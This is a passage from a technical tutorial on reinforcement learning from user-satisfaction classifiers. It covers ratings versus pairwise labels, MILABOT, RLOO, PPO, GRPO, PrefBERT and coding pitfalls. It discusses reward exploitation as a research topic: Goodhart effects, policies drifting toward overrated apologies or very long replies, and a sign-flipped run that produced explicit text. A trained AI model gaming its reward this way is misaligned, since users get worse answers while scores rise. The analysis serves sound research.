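Mislabeling a rare kind of reply can cause trouble even in a large dataset, though it barely changes an average over all the data. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of their data, where users had complained about a chatbot rightly refusing a request. Without this correction, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90% to 29%. Its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72% to 97%, because it had become biased against refusals in general.

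### Training on ratings or on pairs

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-matched comparison of ratings and pairs for chatbot replies. Paid annotators rated the helpfulness of two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale, then marked which response was better and by how much. The team trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives the higher score to the better of two responses.

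The regression model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, compared with 91.5 for the standard pairwise model and 92.7 for a pairwise version that gave more weight to strong preferences. Training on ratings first and then on weighted pairs gave 93.7, which suggests that the two kinds of label contain partly different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still agreed on a preference 45.5% of the time.

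Ratings need not be worse than pairs, but these ratings were much cleaner than those a live service collects. Several annotators judged each task, and the team discarded judgements that differed too much. When the team kept the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, the best of these scores fell from 93.7 to 92.7.

The regression model's scores typically stayed within the 0-to-4 range of its training data. The best pairwise model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to win as to lose. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the arbitrary constant in pairwise scores can differ from prompt to prompt. A 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than a 2 on another. This is harmless when training only compares replies to the same prompt, but it matters if a developer wants to set a minimum acceptable score.

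Pairwise comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is. Almost everyone prefers a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. If people agree equally often on both, the standard pairwise model gives both pairs the same difference in reward. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only such comparisons can always find the best policy. They asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better of two replies, and collected 25,000 answers. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on the choices. A model trained on amounts should predict amounts better, but the size of the gap indicates that the choices contain little information about the strength of a preference.

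Peng and colleagues' experiment is closer to a live service, since their labels came from real users' reactions. On a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can resist superficial features such as length, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7, compared with 62.8 for the best of eight other reward models. On RewardBench it scored 86.0, while the best of the others scored 95.1. Taking the same amount of data from ten times as many users improved the reward model, which gives a service with many customers an advantage over a small group of annotators.

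The team then used the model to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. The chatbot wrote eight replies to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring reply more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one. Because this method uses only these two replies, it depends less on the exact size of the reward than policy gradient methods do. The researchers avoided full reinforcement learning because of its cost and instability. The chatbot's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM scored the replies.

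### MILABOT, a chatbot trained on users' scores

The most detailed early attempt to turn 1-to-5 ratings into a reward was MILABOT, which a Montreal team built in 2017 for a competition on Amazon's Alexa. Its 22 components proposed replies using templates, search or neural networks, and its policy learned to choose among these proposals rather than write replies itself.

The team paid crowdworkers to rate how appropriate candidate replies were, collecting 199,678 labels. A neural network took 1,458 features of the conversation and the candidate, and produced five probabilities, one per rating. The last layer multiplied these by the fixed values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and added the results to get the expected rating. The researchers had no data to learn better values from.

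The team lowered every label of 5 to a 4 for four components that often produced generic replies, because crowdworkers tended to overrate these replies, which are acceptable once but tedious when repeated. On test data, the network's scores correlated with the labels at 0.40, and its squared error was 1.10, compared with 1.30 for always guessing the average. About 46% of the replies it chose were still "poor" or "very poor", partly because the candidates were often bad.

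Because crowdworkers' opinions of single replies may differ from users' opinions of a conversation, the team fitted a second model, the learned reward, to the scores that Alexa users gave at the end of 4,340 conversations. The model was a linear regression on 23 features, and its target for every turn was the score of the whole conversation. On test conversations, its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with users' scores, and its squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for guessing the average. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* attributes these weak results to the small dataset and the many other influences on a score, such as speech recognition errors and the user's mood.

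The team trained several policies and estimated from recorded conversations what score each would receive. It then assigned real users to the policies at random:

| What the policy learned from | Estimated score | Estimated turns | Users' average score, first live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker labels | 2.06 | 8.19 | 2.80 ± 0.21 |
| Learned reward, by fitting its predictions | 0.94 | 3.66 | 2.74 ± 0.21 |
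| Learned reward, by policy gradient | 1.29 | 5.02 | 2.84 ± 0.23 |
| Users' scores directly, by policy gradient | 2.45 | 10.08 | 2.86 ± 0.21 |
| Crowdworker classifier, in simulated conversations | 2.08 | 8.28 | 3.15 ± 0.20 |
| Nothing (a hand-written rule) | – | – | 2.86 ± 0.22 |

(The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.)

The estimates that make the learned reward look disastrous are unreliable. They give each recorded reply more weight if the new policy would choose it more often than the old one did. The researchers simplified these weights to reduce noise, but this biased the estimates. They also warn that the policy with the highest estimate was trained to maximise that same estimate. One estimated average score is 0.94, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1.

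The estimated turns column uses the same weights but counts each turn as 1. The estimated score divided by the estimated turns is between 0.24 and 0.26 for all five policies. Nearly all of the difference between 0.94 and 2.45 therefore comes from the total weight each policy received, and hardly any from better-scored turns.

Users' ratings of the policies differed much less. The two policies trained on the learned reward averaged 2.74 and 2.84, and the policy trained directly on users' scores averaged 2.86. With about 200 users per policy, these differences are well within the margin of error. None of the three did better than the hand-written rule, which used a question-answering service when it had a reply and a template-based chatbot otherwise.

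The policy trained in simulated conversations got its reward from the crowdworker classifier, with values from −2 to 2 in place of 1 to 5. It won the first test by a statistically significant margin. In a second test, it averaged 2.92 and the policy trained directly on users' scores averaged 3.06. In a third, it averaged 3.06 and the other policy averaged 3.03. Neither difference was significant. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* notes that the users changed between tests, and that the later ones included fewer children and had higher expectations. The first win may also have been partly luck, since the best of six noisy averages tends to be an overestimate.

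MILABOT therefore provides no good evidence that a learned reward harms or helps a chatbot. It does show that a classifier may learn little from a few thousand scores of whole conversations.

### Why an accurate classifier can be a poor reward

Developers usually test a classifier on ratings they held out of its training data. Low error on this test doesn't guarantee low regret, which is the gap between the best average rating a policy could achieve and the average rating the trained policy gets.

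Suppose one in 1,000 of the old chatbot's replies consists of little but apologies. Users rate these replies 2.0 on average, but the classifier predicts 4.8. The mistake adds only 0.001 × 2.8² ≈ 0.008 to the average squared error, which nobody would notice because the unpredictable part of users' ratings alone can add about 1. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more common. If the policy ends up writing only these replies, its predicted rating will be 4.8 and its actual rating 2.0. If the best available replies would have averaged 4.3, the regret is 2.3 points. With ten times as many held-out ratings, the mistake would still add only about 0.008 to the average squared error, because these replies would still be one in 1,000.

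*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains geometrically how optimising an imperfect reward beyond a critical point lowers true performance. Learned rewards can also fail when researchers reuse them to train new policies from scratch, as *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* shows in simple control tasks. A company runs a similar risk if it keeps a frozen satisfaction classifier to train its next chatbot.

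A classifier can also do well on held-out tests without being able to tell good replies from bad ones. Suppose half of a chatbot's prompts are about opening hours, with an average rating of 4.5, and half are about lost parcels, with an average of 2.5. Ratings within each group have a variance of 1. A classifier that predicts ratings from the topic alone would have a correlation of 0.71 with users' ratings, far better than most classifiers in the literature. It would be useless as a reward because all replies to a prompt would get the same score.

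MILABOT's learned reward had a milder form of this problem. Of its 23 features, 14 described the user's last message or the length of the conversation, so they were the same for every candidate reply. In a linear model, such features add the same amount to every candidate's score and can't help choose between them. The rank correlation was already low, at 0.19, and some of it may have come from these features and been of no use to the policy.

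Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse the differences in reward between replies to the same prompt. They define accuracy as the share of pairs of outputs that the reward model ranks correctly. The reward variance is the average squared distance between the reward of an output and the mean reward, over the outputs that the policy tends to produce for a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

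(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Suppose users would rate four equally likely replies 2, 3, 4 and 5. One classifier scores them 3.88, 3.89, 3.91 and 3.92. It ranks every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores is only 0.00025. A less accurate classifier scores them 2.5, 2.0, 4.5 and 4.0. It ranks two of the six pairs wrongly, but its scores have a variance of 1.06. If all prompts are like this one, the minimum training time is about 16 times longer with the accurate classifier. Training with the less accurate one will quickly make the two worse replies less likely, but with enough training the policy will also produce the reply rated 4 more often than the one rated 5.

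Developers can rescale rewards to increase their variance, as Razin and colleagues did in their experiments. But a single scaling factor doesn't help when the classifier separates replies well on some prompts and barely at all on others. Satisfaction classifiers tend to give replies similar scores because ratings are so noisy that the best prediction is usually close to the average. MILABOT's learned reward reduced the squared error by only 0.03. If it was well calibrated, its predictions had a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, and part of that variation came from features that were the same for every candidate reply.

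The variance of the reward depends on the policy (the language model being trained) as well as on the classifier. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's typical outputs and nearly identical scores to another's. A classifier that worked well for training a large chatbot may therefore work poorly for training a small one. The theorems that compare reward models assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters were consistent with the theorems. In some cases, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward.

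Other experiments also find that a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to the quality of the policy trained on it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two in a synthetic setting, and reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did, on tests of relevance, factuality and completeness. Those tests used other reward models as judges, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings would be. Making a classifier less accurate on purpose would be a mistake, since accuracy may have varied along with other properties, such as the spread of the rewards.

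A more informative test would use several replies to each prompt, written by the policy the developer plans to train. New users would each see and rate one reply, chosen at random. The developer could then check whether replies with higher predicted ratings get higher average ratings than other replies to the same prompt. With this comparison, the classifier can't score well just by recognising easy prompts, and the developer can see how far apart the rewards are for replies to the same prompt. The test needs many ratings per prompt, and the developer would have to repeat it during training because training changes the policy's replies.

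## Updating the model from one score per output

The classifier returns one number for each reply, and training has to turn that number into small changes to hundreds of millions of weights. Neural networks normally learn by following a gradient, which lists how fast some quantity rises as each weight increases. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that raises the quantity. The satisfaction classifier is also a neural network, but training can't follow the gradient of its predicted rating all the way back to the policy's weights, because the gradient can't pass through the step where the policy draws its tokens.

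### Why the score cannot flow back through the text

Suppose the policy gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.20 as the first token of a reply, and draws it. A tiny change to one weight then raises that probability to 0.2001. With the same random numbers, the policy almost certainly produces the same text, and the classifier gives it the same score. Very rarely, the change tips the draw to another token and the score jumps. Because the score is flat except for these jumps, its slope with respect to the weight is not useful for updating the model.

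The program can still compute a gradient for the classifier's input, the list of numbers that represents each token. But following that gradient leads to numbers that don't match any token. Some methods give the classifier a weighted blend of several tokens so that the gradient can reach the language model. The classifier then scores input unlike anything users have rated, and the two models need the same vocabulary of tokens.

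Policy gradient methods leave the text alone and change how probable it is.

### The REINFORCE estimator

Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the reward of each possible output multiplied by its probability and added up:

J = Σ p(y | x) × R(y), summed over all outputs y

Deriving a gradient that a program can estimate takes three steps. The symbol ∇ means the gradient with respect to the policy's weights.

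1. The classifier is frozen, so R(y) doesn't depend on the policy's weights. Only the probabilities change: ∇J = Σ R(y) × ∇p(y | x).
2. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, which rearranges to ∇p = p × ∇log p.
3. Substituting this gives ∇J = Σ p(y | x) × R(y) × ∇log p(y | x).

The last sum weights each output by its probability, so it is the average of R × ∇log p over the policy's outputs. There are too many possible outputs to compute this average exactly, but a program can estimate it by averaging over a few outputs sampled from the policy. This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Williams published in 1992. It needs the score but not the classifier's gradient, so it would work equally well if a person entered the scores.

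In a simple example of the estimator, the policy has only two possible replies. Offering to trace the parcel scores 4.2 and has a probability of 0.2. Reciting the delivery rules scores 3.0 and has a probability of 0.8. The policy has a single weight θ, and the probability of the offer is 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)). ∇log p is therefore 0.8 when the policy samples the offer and −0.2 when it samples the recital.

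| Reply drawn | Probability | R × ∇log p | (R − 3.24) × ∇log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to trace | 0.2 | 3.36 | 0.77 |
| Recital of rules | 0.8 | −0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The average in the third column is positive, so training will raise θ and make the offer more common. But four times out of five the policy samples the recital, and the update then makes the recital more probable, because its score of 3.0 is positive and REINFORCE raises the probability of any output with a positive reward. Only the rarer, larger updates from the offer correct this.

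### Baselines

The last column of the table subtracts 3.24, the average reward for this prompt, from each reward before multiplying. Both draws now move θ in the right direction, and the average update is still 0.19. The standard deviation of a single update falls from 1.58 to 0.29, so the program needs about one-thirtieth as many samples for the same precision.

The number subtracted is the baseline, and the difference that remains is the advantage. Subtracting any constant b leaves the average unchanged, because the term it adds is

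b × Σ p × ∇log p = b × Σ ∇p = b × ∇(Σ p) = b × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all outputs always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument requires that b not depend on the output it is subtracted from. It allows b to depend on the prompt, as it does in a good baseline.

A simple baseline is the running average of all rewards so far, but it works poorly when prompts differ in difficulty. If replies about opening hours average 4.5 and replies about lost parcels average 2.5, a baseline of 3.5 gives nearly every reply about opening hours a positive advantage, including the bad ones. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) recommends REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, or RLOO. The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average score of the others. As the RLHF Book explains, leaving out a reply's own score keeps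 the baseline independent of that reply, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the parcel message and the classifier scores them 4.2, 3.8, 3.0 and 3.0. The last three average 3.27, so the first reply has an advantage of 0.93. The same calculation gives 0.40 for the second reply and −0.67 for each of the other two.

### Every token gets the same credit

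The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Multiplying this sum by the advantage scales every term by the same number. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) gives the resulting RLOO loss as the negative of the advantage times the summed log-probabilities, averaged over the replies. The program treats the advantages as constants when it computes the gradient.

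If the best of the four replies offers to trace the parcel and also promises that it will arrive tomorrow, the offer, the promise and the punctuation all get the same score of 0.93. The classifier may have given the high score because of only one of these, but the update doesn't record which.

With enough samples, much of this accidental credit cancels. If all four replies begin with "Sorry", the updates to that token's probability cancel out, because leave-one-out advantages always sum to zero. If only the best reply happens to begin with "Certainly!", that opening becomes more probable, and the policy has to write more replies before the updates reflect its real effect on the score. Long replies contain more tokens that receive accidental credit, so their updates are noisier.

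Some methods give different tokens different credit. *Grad2Reward* (2026) assigns a reward to each token and credits each token with the rewards from that point onwards, minus a baseline from the other replies. *PS-PPO* (2026) keeps one advantage for the whole reply but trains only on an opening portion of random length. According to the paper, the outcome is often predictable well before the end, so training on the remaining tokens takes computation and adds little. The length is random because late tokens sometimes matter, for instance when a model corrects itself.

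### Whole outputs or single tokens as actions

RLOO treats the whole reply as a single action with one score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual method in early RLHF work, treats each token as an action. The classifier's score arrives only at the last token, so PPO trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the final score from an unfinished reply. If the prediction rises from 3.4 to 4.1 when the policy adds the words "trace your parcel", PPO can attribute the increase to those words.

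A setting called λ controls how much PPO relies on these predictions. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is the change in predicted score from one token to the next. At λ = 1, it is the reply's actual score minus the prediction at that point. Lower values reduce noise but introduce more of the value model's errors. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with four values of λ, the reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased, which suggests that noise was not the main problem. They argue that this is because a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, unlike the untrained policies that PPO was designed to train.

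PPO also limits how much the policy learns from one batch of replies. The program uses each batch for several updates, during which the policy drifts from the version that wrote the replies. For each token, PPO divides the new probability by the old one and stops rewarding increases once this ratio passes a limit such as 1.2. If a token has a positive advantage and its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the ratio is 1.25, so PPO stops pushing it up. In the Llama and Pythia experiments, this limit applied less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

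Ahmadian and colleagues then compared complete methods. They used GPT-4 to judge each model's outputs against reference summaries in one task and against the preferred replies from a dialogue dataset in the other. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four outputs per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
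| RLOO, two outputs per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient per token, learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

In the third and fourth rows, the version that treats the whole output as one action did at least as well in every column as the version that takes unfinished replies into account. Comparing several outputs for the same prompt brought a larger gain.

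PPO's poor result with Llama is weaker evidence against PPO than it appears. Its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four outputs, which suggests that the run went wrong. Across the five methods in that column, longer average replies always went with a higher win rate, and language models used as judges tend to favour longer replies. RLOO's simplicity and lower compute requirements are stronger reasons to use it at small scale than these win rates.

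### GRPO and the memory each method needs

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also compares several replies to the same prompt and has no value model. It subtracts the group's average score and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

For scores of 4.2, 3.8, 3.0 and 3.0, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.52, so GRPO's advantages are 1.35, 0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the first reply's advantage is 0.70, three quarters of the 0.93 that RLOO gives it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that subtracting the group mean always gives the leave-one-out advantage times a constant. With four replies the constant is 3/4, and multiplying by it has the same effect as slightly lowering the learning rate. The main difference between RLOO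 and GRPO is therefore the division by the standard deviation. GRPO usually also keeps PPO's limit on probability ratios.

Memory is the practical reason why small teams avoid PPO. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes for each parameter in training, which covers the weight, its gradient and the running averages that the optimiser keeps, and 2 bytes for each frozen parameter. For a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and a classifier with 150 million, that gives the following figures, leaving out the memory for the text in process:

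| Model | RLOO or GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, in training | 24 GB | 24 GB |
| Reference model, frozen | 3 GB | 3 GB |
| Satisfaction classifier, frozen | 0.3 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Value model of the policy's size, in training | – | 24 GB |
| Total | 27.3 GB | 51.3 GB |

RLOO needs 47% less memory than PPO by this estimate. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), which introduced RLOO into a widely used training library, reports that it needs 50–70% less. It also found RLOO twice as fast as PPO with a 1-billion-parameter model and up to three times as fast with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One drawback of RLOO is that the policy has to generate several replies to each prompt before it can be updated on any of them.

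The value model can be smaller than the policy. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) initializes it from a copy of the reward model. With a 150-million-parameter classifier, the copy would add only about 2.4 GB, which would remove most of PPO's memory disadvantage. But the value model has to score unfinished replies token by token, and a satisfaction classifier is trained only on finished ones. Many small classifiers also read text in both directions, which makes them poorly suited to token-by-token scoring.

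### How GRPO magnifies classifier noise

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group of replies about the same influence on the policy, whether the replies differ greatly or hardly at all:

| Scores | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2, 3.8, 3.0, 3.0 | 0.93, 0.40, −0.67, −0.67 | 1.35, 0.58, −0.96, −0.96 |
| 4.02, 4.01, 4.00, 4.00 | 0.02, 0.00, −0.01, −0.01 | 1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90 |

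The difference between 4.02 and 4.00 is too small for a satisfaction classifier to measure reliably. If the developer retrained the classifier on a slightly different sample of ratings, the first reply might score 4.00 and the last 4.02, which would swap their GRPO advantages of 1.51 and −0.90. Under RLOO, either set of scores would barely change the policy.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out the extreme case. If seven of eight replies have equal scores and the eighth is higher by any amount at all, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and each of the others gets −0.35. These are the advantages that one correct answer among seven wrong ones would get. (This paper calculates the standard deviation slightly differently. Its version would change the first row of GRPO advantages in the table to 1.17, 0.50, −0.83 and −0.83.)

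*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a prompt's GRPO update is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards. The two groups in the table have variances of 0.27 and 0.00007, so, other things being equal, the minimum is almost 4,000 times higher for the near-tied group.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found experimentally, consistent with the algebra, that dropping the division improved results when the reward was a noisy score on a continuous scale. Dropping it made little difference on mathematics problems, where a program marks each answer right or wrong without error. GRPO became popular on problems with such right-or-wrong rewards, but a satisfaction classifier gives noisy, continuous scores.

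Two well-known variants of GRPO change this step. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, as RLOO does. DAPO keeps the division but discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong. That filter would discard almost no groups here, because a classifier's scores are almost never exactly equal. Adding a constant to the standard deviation before dividing works better. With a constant of 0.1, the top advantage in the near-tied group falls from 1.51 to 0.12, while the top advantage in the other group falls only from 1.35 to 1.13. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* considers dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which also lets each group count in proportion to how much its replies differ.

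GRPO's division prevents training from slowing down when a classifier gives nearly equal scores to all replies. This helps when small differences in score are reliable, as they might be after thousands of ratings of similar replies. RLOO is the safer default with the classifiers described so far, whose predictions correlate with users' ratings at 0.5 or less.

Averaging over many replies reduces random errors in the reward but not consistent ones. Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward and found that RLOO's performance suffered much less than that of a method that learns only from the top-scoring reply. They drew the noise separately for each reply, so it tended to cancel. A frozen classifier overrates the same text, such as an apology, in every batch, so averaging doesn't remove its errors.

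### PrefBERT: a small scorer training small models

Li and colleagues ran the closest published test of a small rating model as the reward for small language models. They trained PrefBERT, a regression model with 150 million parameters, on 19,000 examples scored from 1 to 5. They then used it in GRPO to train the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with four replies per prompt and a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply. The 29,536 training prompts were general instructions, requests that a language model had written to fit existing documents, and questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. One pass over these prompts produced about 118,000 replies, compared with two million in each run by Ziegler and colleagues.

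For comparison, the team trained the same models with three other rewards. ROUGE-L measures a reply's word overlap with a reference answer, and BERTScore measures how similar the two are in meaning. GRM-Llama-3B is a reward model twenty times the size of PrefBERT, trained on pairs of replies. The team also fine-tuned the models directly on the reference answers. GPT-4 then rated replies to 3,346 test prompts from 1 to 5, and four of the paper's authors rated replies to 150 of those prompts without seeing the models' names.

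| Reward | GPT-4's rating, 1.5B model | GPT-4's rating, 3B model | Authors' rating, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| None (supervised fine-tuning) | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 |

GPT-4 rated the 3-billion-parameter model trained with PrefBERT higher than the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (3.69) and nearly as high as the 72-billion-parameter one (4.13). The authors' ratings also put the PrefBERT model first among the small models, but it led the original by 0.15 points instead of 0.39, and the ROUGE-L model by only 0.05.

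The figure of 3.36 may be a mistake. The same table in the paper gives PrefBERT averages of 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5 on the three kinds of prompt, so the overall average can't be below 3.5. If the separate figures are right, the gain over the original model was closer to 0.3. The raters also had a financial and professional interest in the outcome, as is ordinary in academic work. They may have been able to tell the models apart even with the names hidden, since 81% of the PrefBERT model's replies used formatting such as headings and lists, compared with 29% of the original's.

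Part of PrefBERT's training data came from GPT-4, although Li and colleagues describe the data as human ratings. One of its two sources is a dataset that Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) built in *Prometheus 2* by pairing up answers from an earlier collection. To make that collection, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, asked GPT-4 to write five answers to each of 20,000 instructions, one for each score from 1 to 5. Each answer's score is the one GPT-4 was told to aim for, and nobody rated the answer afterward. The other source is *MOCHA*, for which Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) paid Mechanical Turk workers to rate how closely short answers to reading-comprehension questions matched a correct answer. Li and colleagues do not say how many of the 19,000 examples came from each source.

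None of this used data on user satisfaction. GPT-4 also supplied some of the scorer's training data and then judged the result, so some of the gain in GPT-4's ratings may reflect preferences that the scorer learned from it. That could help explain why the authors saw a smaller improvement than GPT-4's ratings showed.

PrefBERT also has an easier task than a satisfaction classifier. It scores how well the policy's reply measures up to a reference answer, without using the prompt. A support chatbot has no reference answer to "My parcel is a week late", so a satisfaction classifier has to score the reply alone. Among the rewards in this experiment, only GRM-Llama-3B also worked without a reference answer. GPT-4 gave the model trained with it the best ratings, but the authors rated that model well below the untrained one. It had learned to write 710 words per reply, compared with 194 for the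 untrained model and 258 for the model trained with PrefBERT, and it reached the length limit within 60 training steps.

The data may have protected PrefBERT from the same failure. *Prometheus* kept the answers at each score to similar lengths so that an evaluator couldn't learn to equate long with good. Ratings from a live service aren't balanced this way.

A reply can improve in style and still be wrong, as one published example shows. The PrefBERT model was asked to say in three sentences who Jagadeesh Kanna is. Its reply begins with "Certainly!" and describes a technology entrepreneur who founded an online furniture company, while the reference answer describes an actor and director in Kannada-language cinema. Li and colleagues present the reply as a success at following instructions and praise its depth and narrative structure. A customer who knew nothing about Kanna might well have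 rated it highly too.

### The origin of the recipe and a run with the wrong sign

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues first combined a pretrained language model, a frozen learned reward, a policy gradient method and a penalty for leaving the reference model, all of which researchers had used before. In their sentiment test, the policy generated 24 tokens to follow a 32- to 64-token excerpt from a novel. The reward was the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the review classifier's probability that the result was positive. PPO made four passes over each batch of 1,024 outputs.

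Training raised the scores the classifier gave the model's outputs. The team also trained a second model on 5,000 comparisons in which people had picked the most positive continuation of a passage. When people compared outputs from the two models, they preferred those from the model trained on human choices 77% of the time. The classifier made errors because it had been trained on product reviews and was applied to stories, and a better policy gradient method would not have fixed them.

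In the team's early trials, labellers' ratings from 1 to 10 were inconsistent, and they also drifted during training as labellers got used to better text from the improving policy. A service that collects new satisfaction ratings after each round of training will probably see the same drift. A reply that earned a 4 last year may earn a 3 from customers who have since got used to a better chatbot.

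In another run, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training made the worst-rated text more probable. That error alone would probably have made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to notice. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and the model kept writing fluent language as training pushed it toward the lowest ratings. Labellers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even for innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and discovered this when training had finished.

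The labellers in that run were reading the model's outputs all night, and the researchers suggested giving them a way to stop training. When a frozen satisfaction classifier supplies the scores, nobody reads the outputs during training unless the developer arranges it. As a quick precaution, the developer can make a single update on one prompt before the real run and check that the highest-scoring reply has become more probable and the lowest-scoring reply less probable.

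### Errors between the policy and the classifier

Most mistakes in the code have less dramatic effects. The policy improves a little or not at all, and the developer blames the ratings. Many occur where the program passes text from the policy to the classifier.

Training programs stop the policy after a fixed number of tokens, which cuts some replies short. The classifier learned from complete replies, so its scores for unfinished ones are unreliable, and a reply that breaks off after a warm apology may score well. Unfinished replies are therefore usually given a fixed low reward. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* uses −10, and Ziegler and colleagues used −1 for continuations without a full stop in the right place.

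The size of this penalty matters more with GRPO than with RLOO. Suppose the fourth reply to the parcel message breaks off, and the scores are 4.2, 3.8, 3.0 and −10. The GRPO advantages are then 0.67, 0.60, 0.46 and −1.73. The gap between the best and worst complete replies has shrunk from 2.31 to 0.21 because the penalty inflates the standard deviation. Giving unfinished replies a 1, the lowest rating on the scale, produces advantages of 0.97, 0.65, 0.00 and −1.62. This penalises the broken reply almost as much and leaves larger gaps between the complete ones.

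*DAPO* (2025) points out that any such penalty also penalizes good reasoning that ran long, and tests two alternatives. One leaves unfinished outputs out of the update. The other deducts more points as an output nears the limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens and a margin of 256, the deduction is zero up to 768 tokens, 0.5 at 896 and 1 at 1,024.

If unfinished outputs are left out of training, the policy never learns to finish. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that leaving them out helped with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, made almost no difference at 24,000 and did harm at 32,000. *Part I* (2025), another study of reasoning models, also found benefits at 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 the outputs became longer. Support replies are far shorter than 8,000 tokens. If more than a few of them hit the developer's limit, the developer should probably raise it.

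**Mishandled end tokens.** A language model marks the end of a reply with a special token. Many programs also use this token as padding, which fills up short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) advise against this in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, because supervised fine-tuning ignores padding. It would also ignore the real end token, and the model would never learn to stop.

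Confusing the padding and end tokens can also corrupt the reward. The reward model in the study by Huang and colleagues computes a score at every token, but only the score at the end token is meaningful. The program finds that score by locating the first padding token and stepping back by one. If the padding and end tokens are identical, it lands one token too early. In the paper's example, it would read 0.24, the score at the question mark, instead of 0.65, the score at the end token. The score one word before the question mark is −1.83, and scores at tokens other than the last were almost always negative.

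The policy and the classifier often come from different model families, which split text into tokens differently and mark the user's and the chatbot's turns differently, so the training program has to turn the policy's tokens back into plain text and format that text exactly as in the classifier's training data. Huang and colleagues start every summary with a space and remove any space after the prompt, because a stray space changes the tokens. If the format is wrong in the same way for every reply, the baseline removes the part of the scoring error that all replies share. The rest of the error distorts the differences between their scores, and the policy learns only from those differences. A developer can check for this by scoring a hundred logged replies with both the program that tested the classifier and the training program, and making sure that the scores match.

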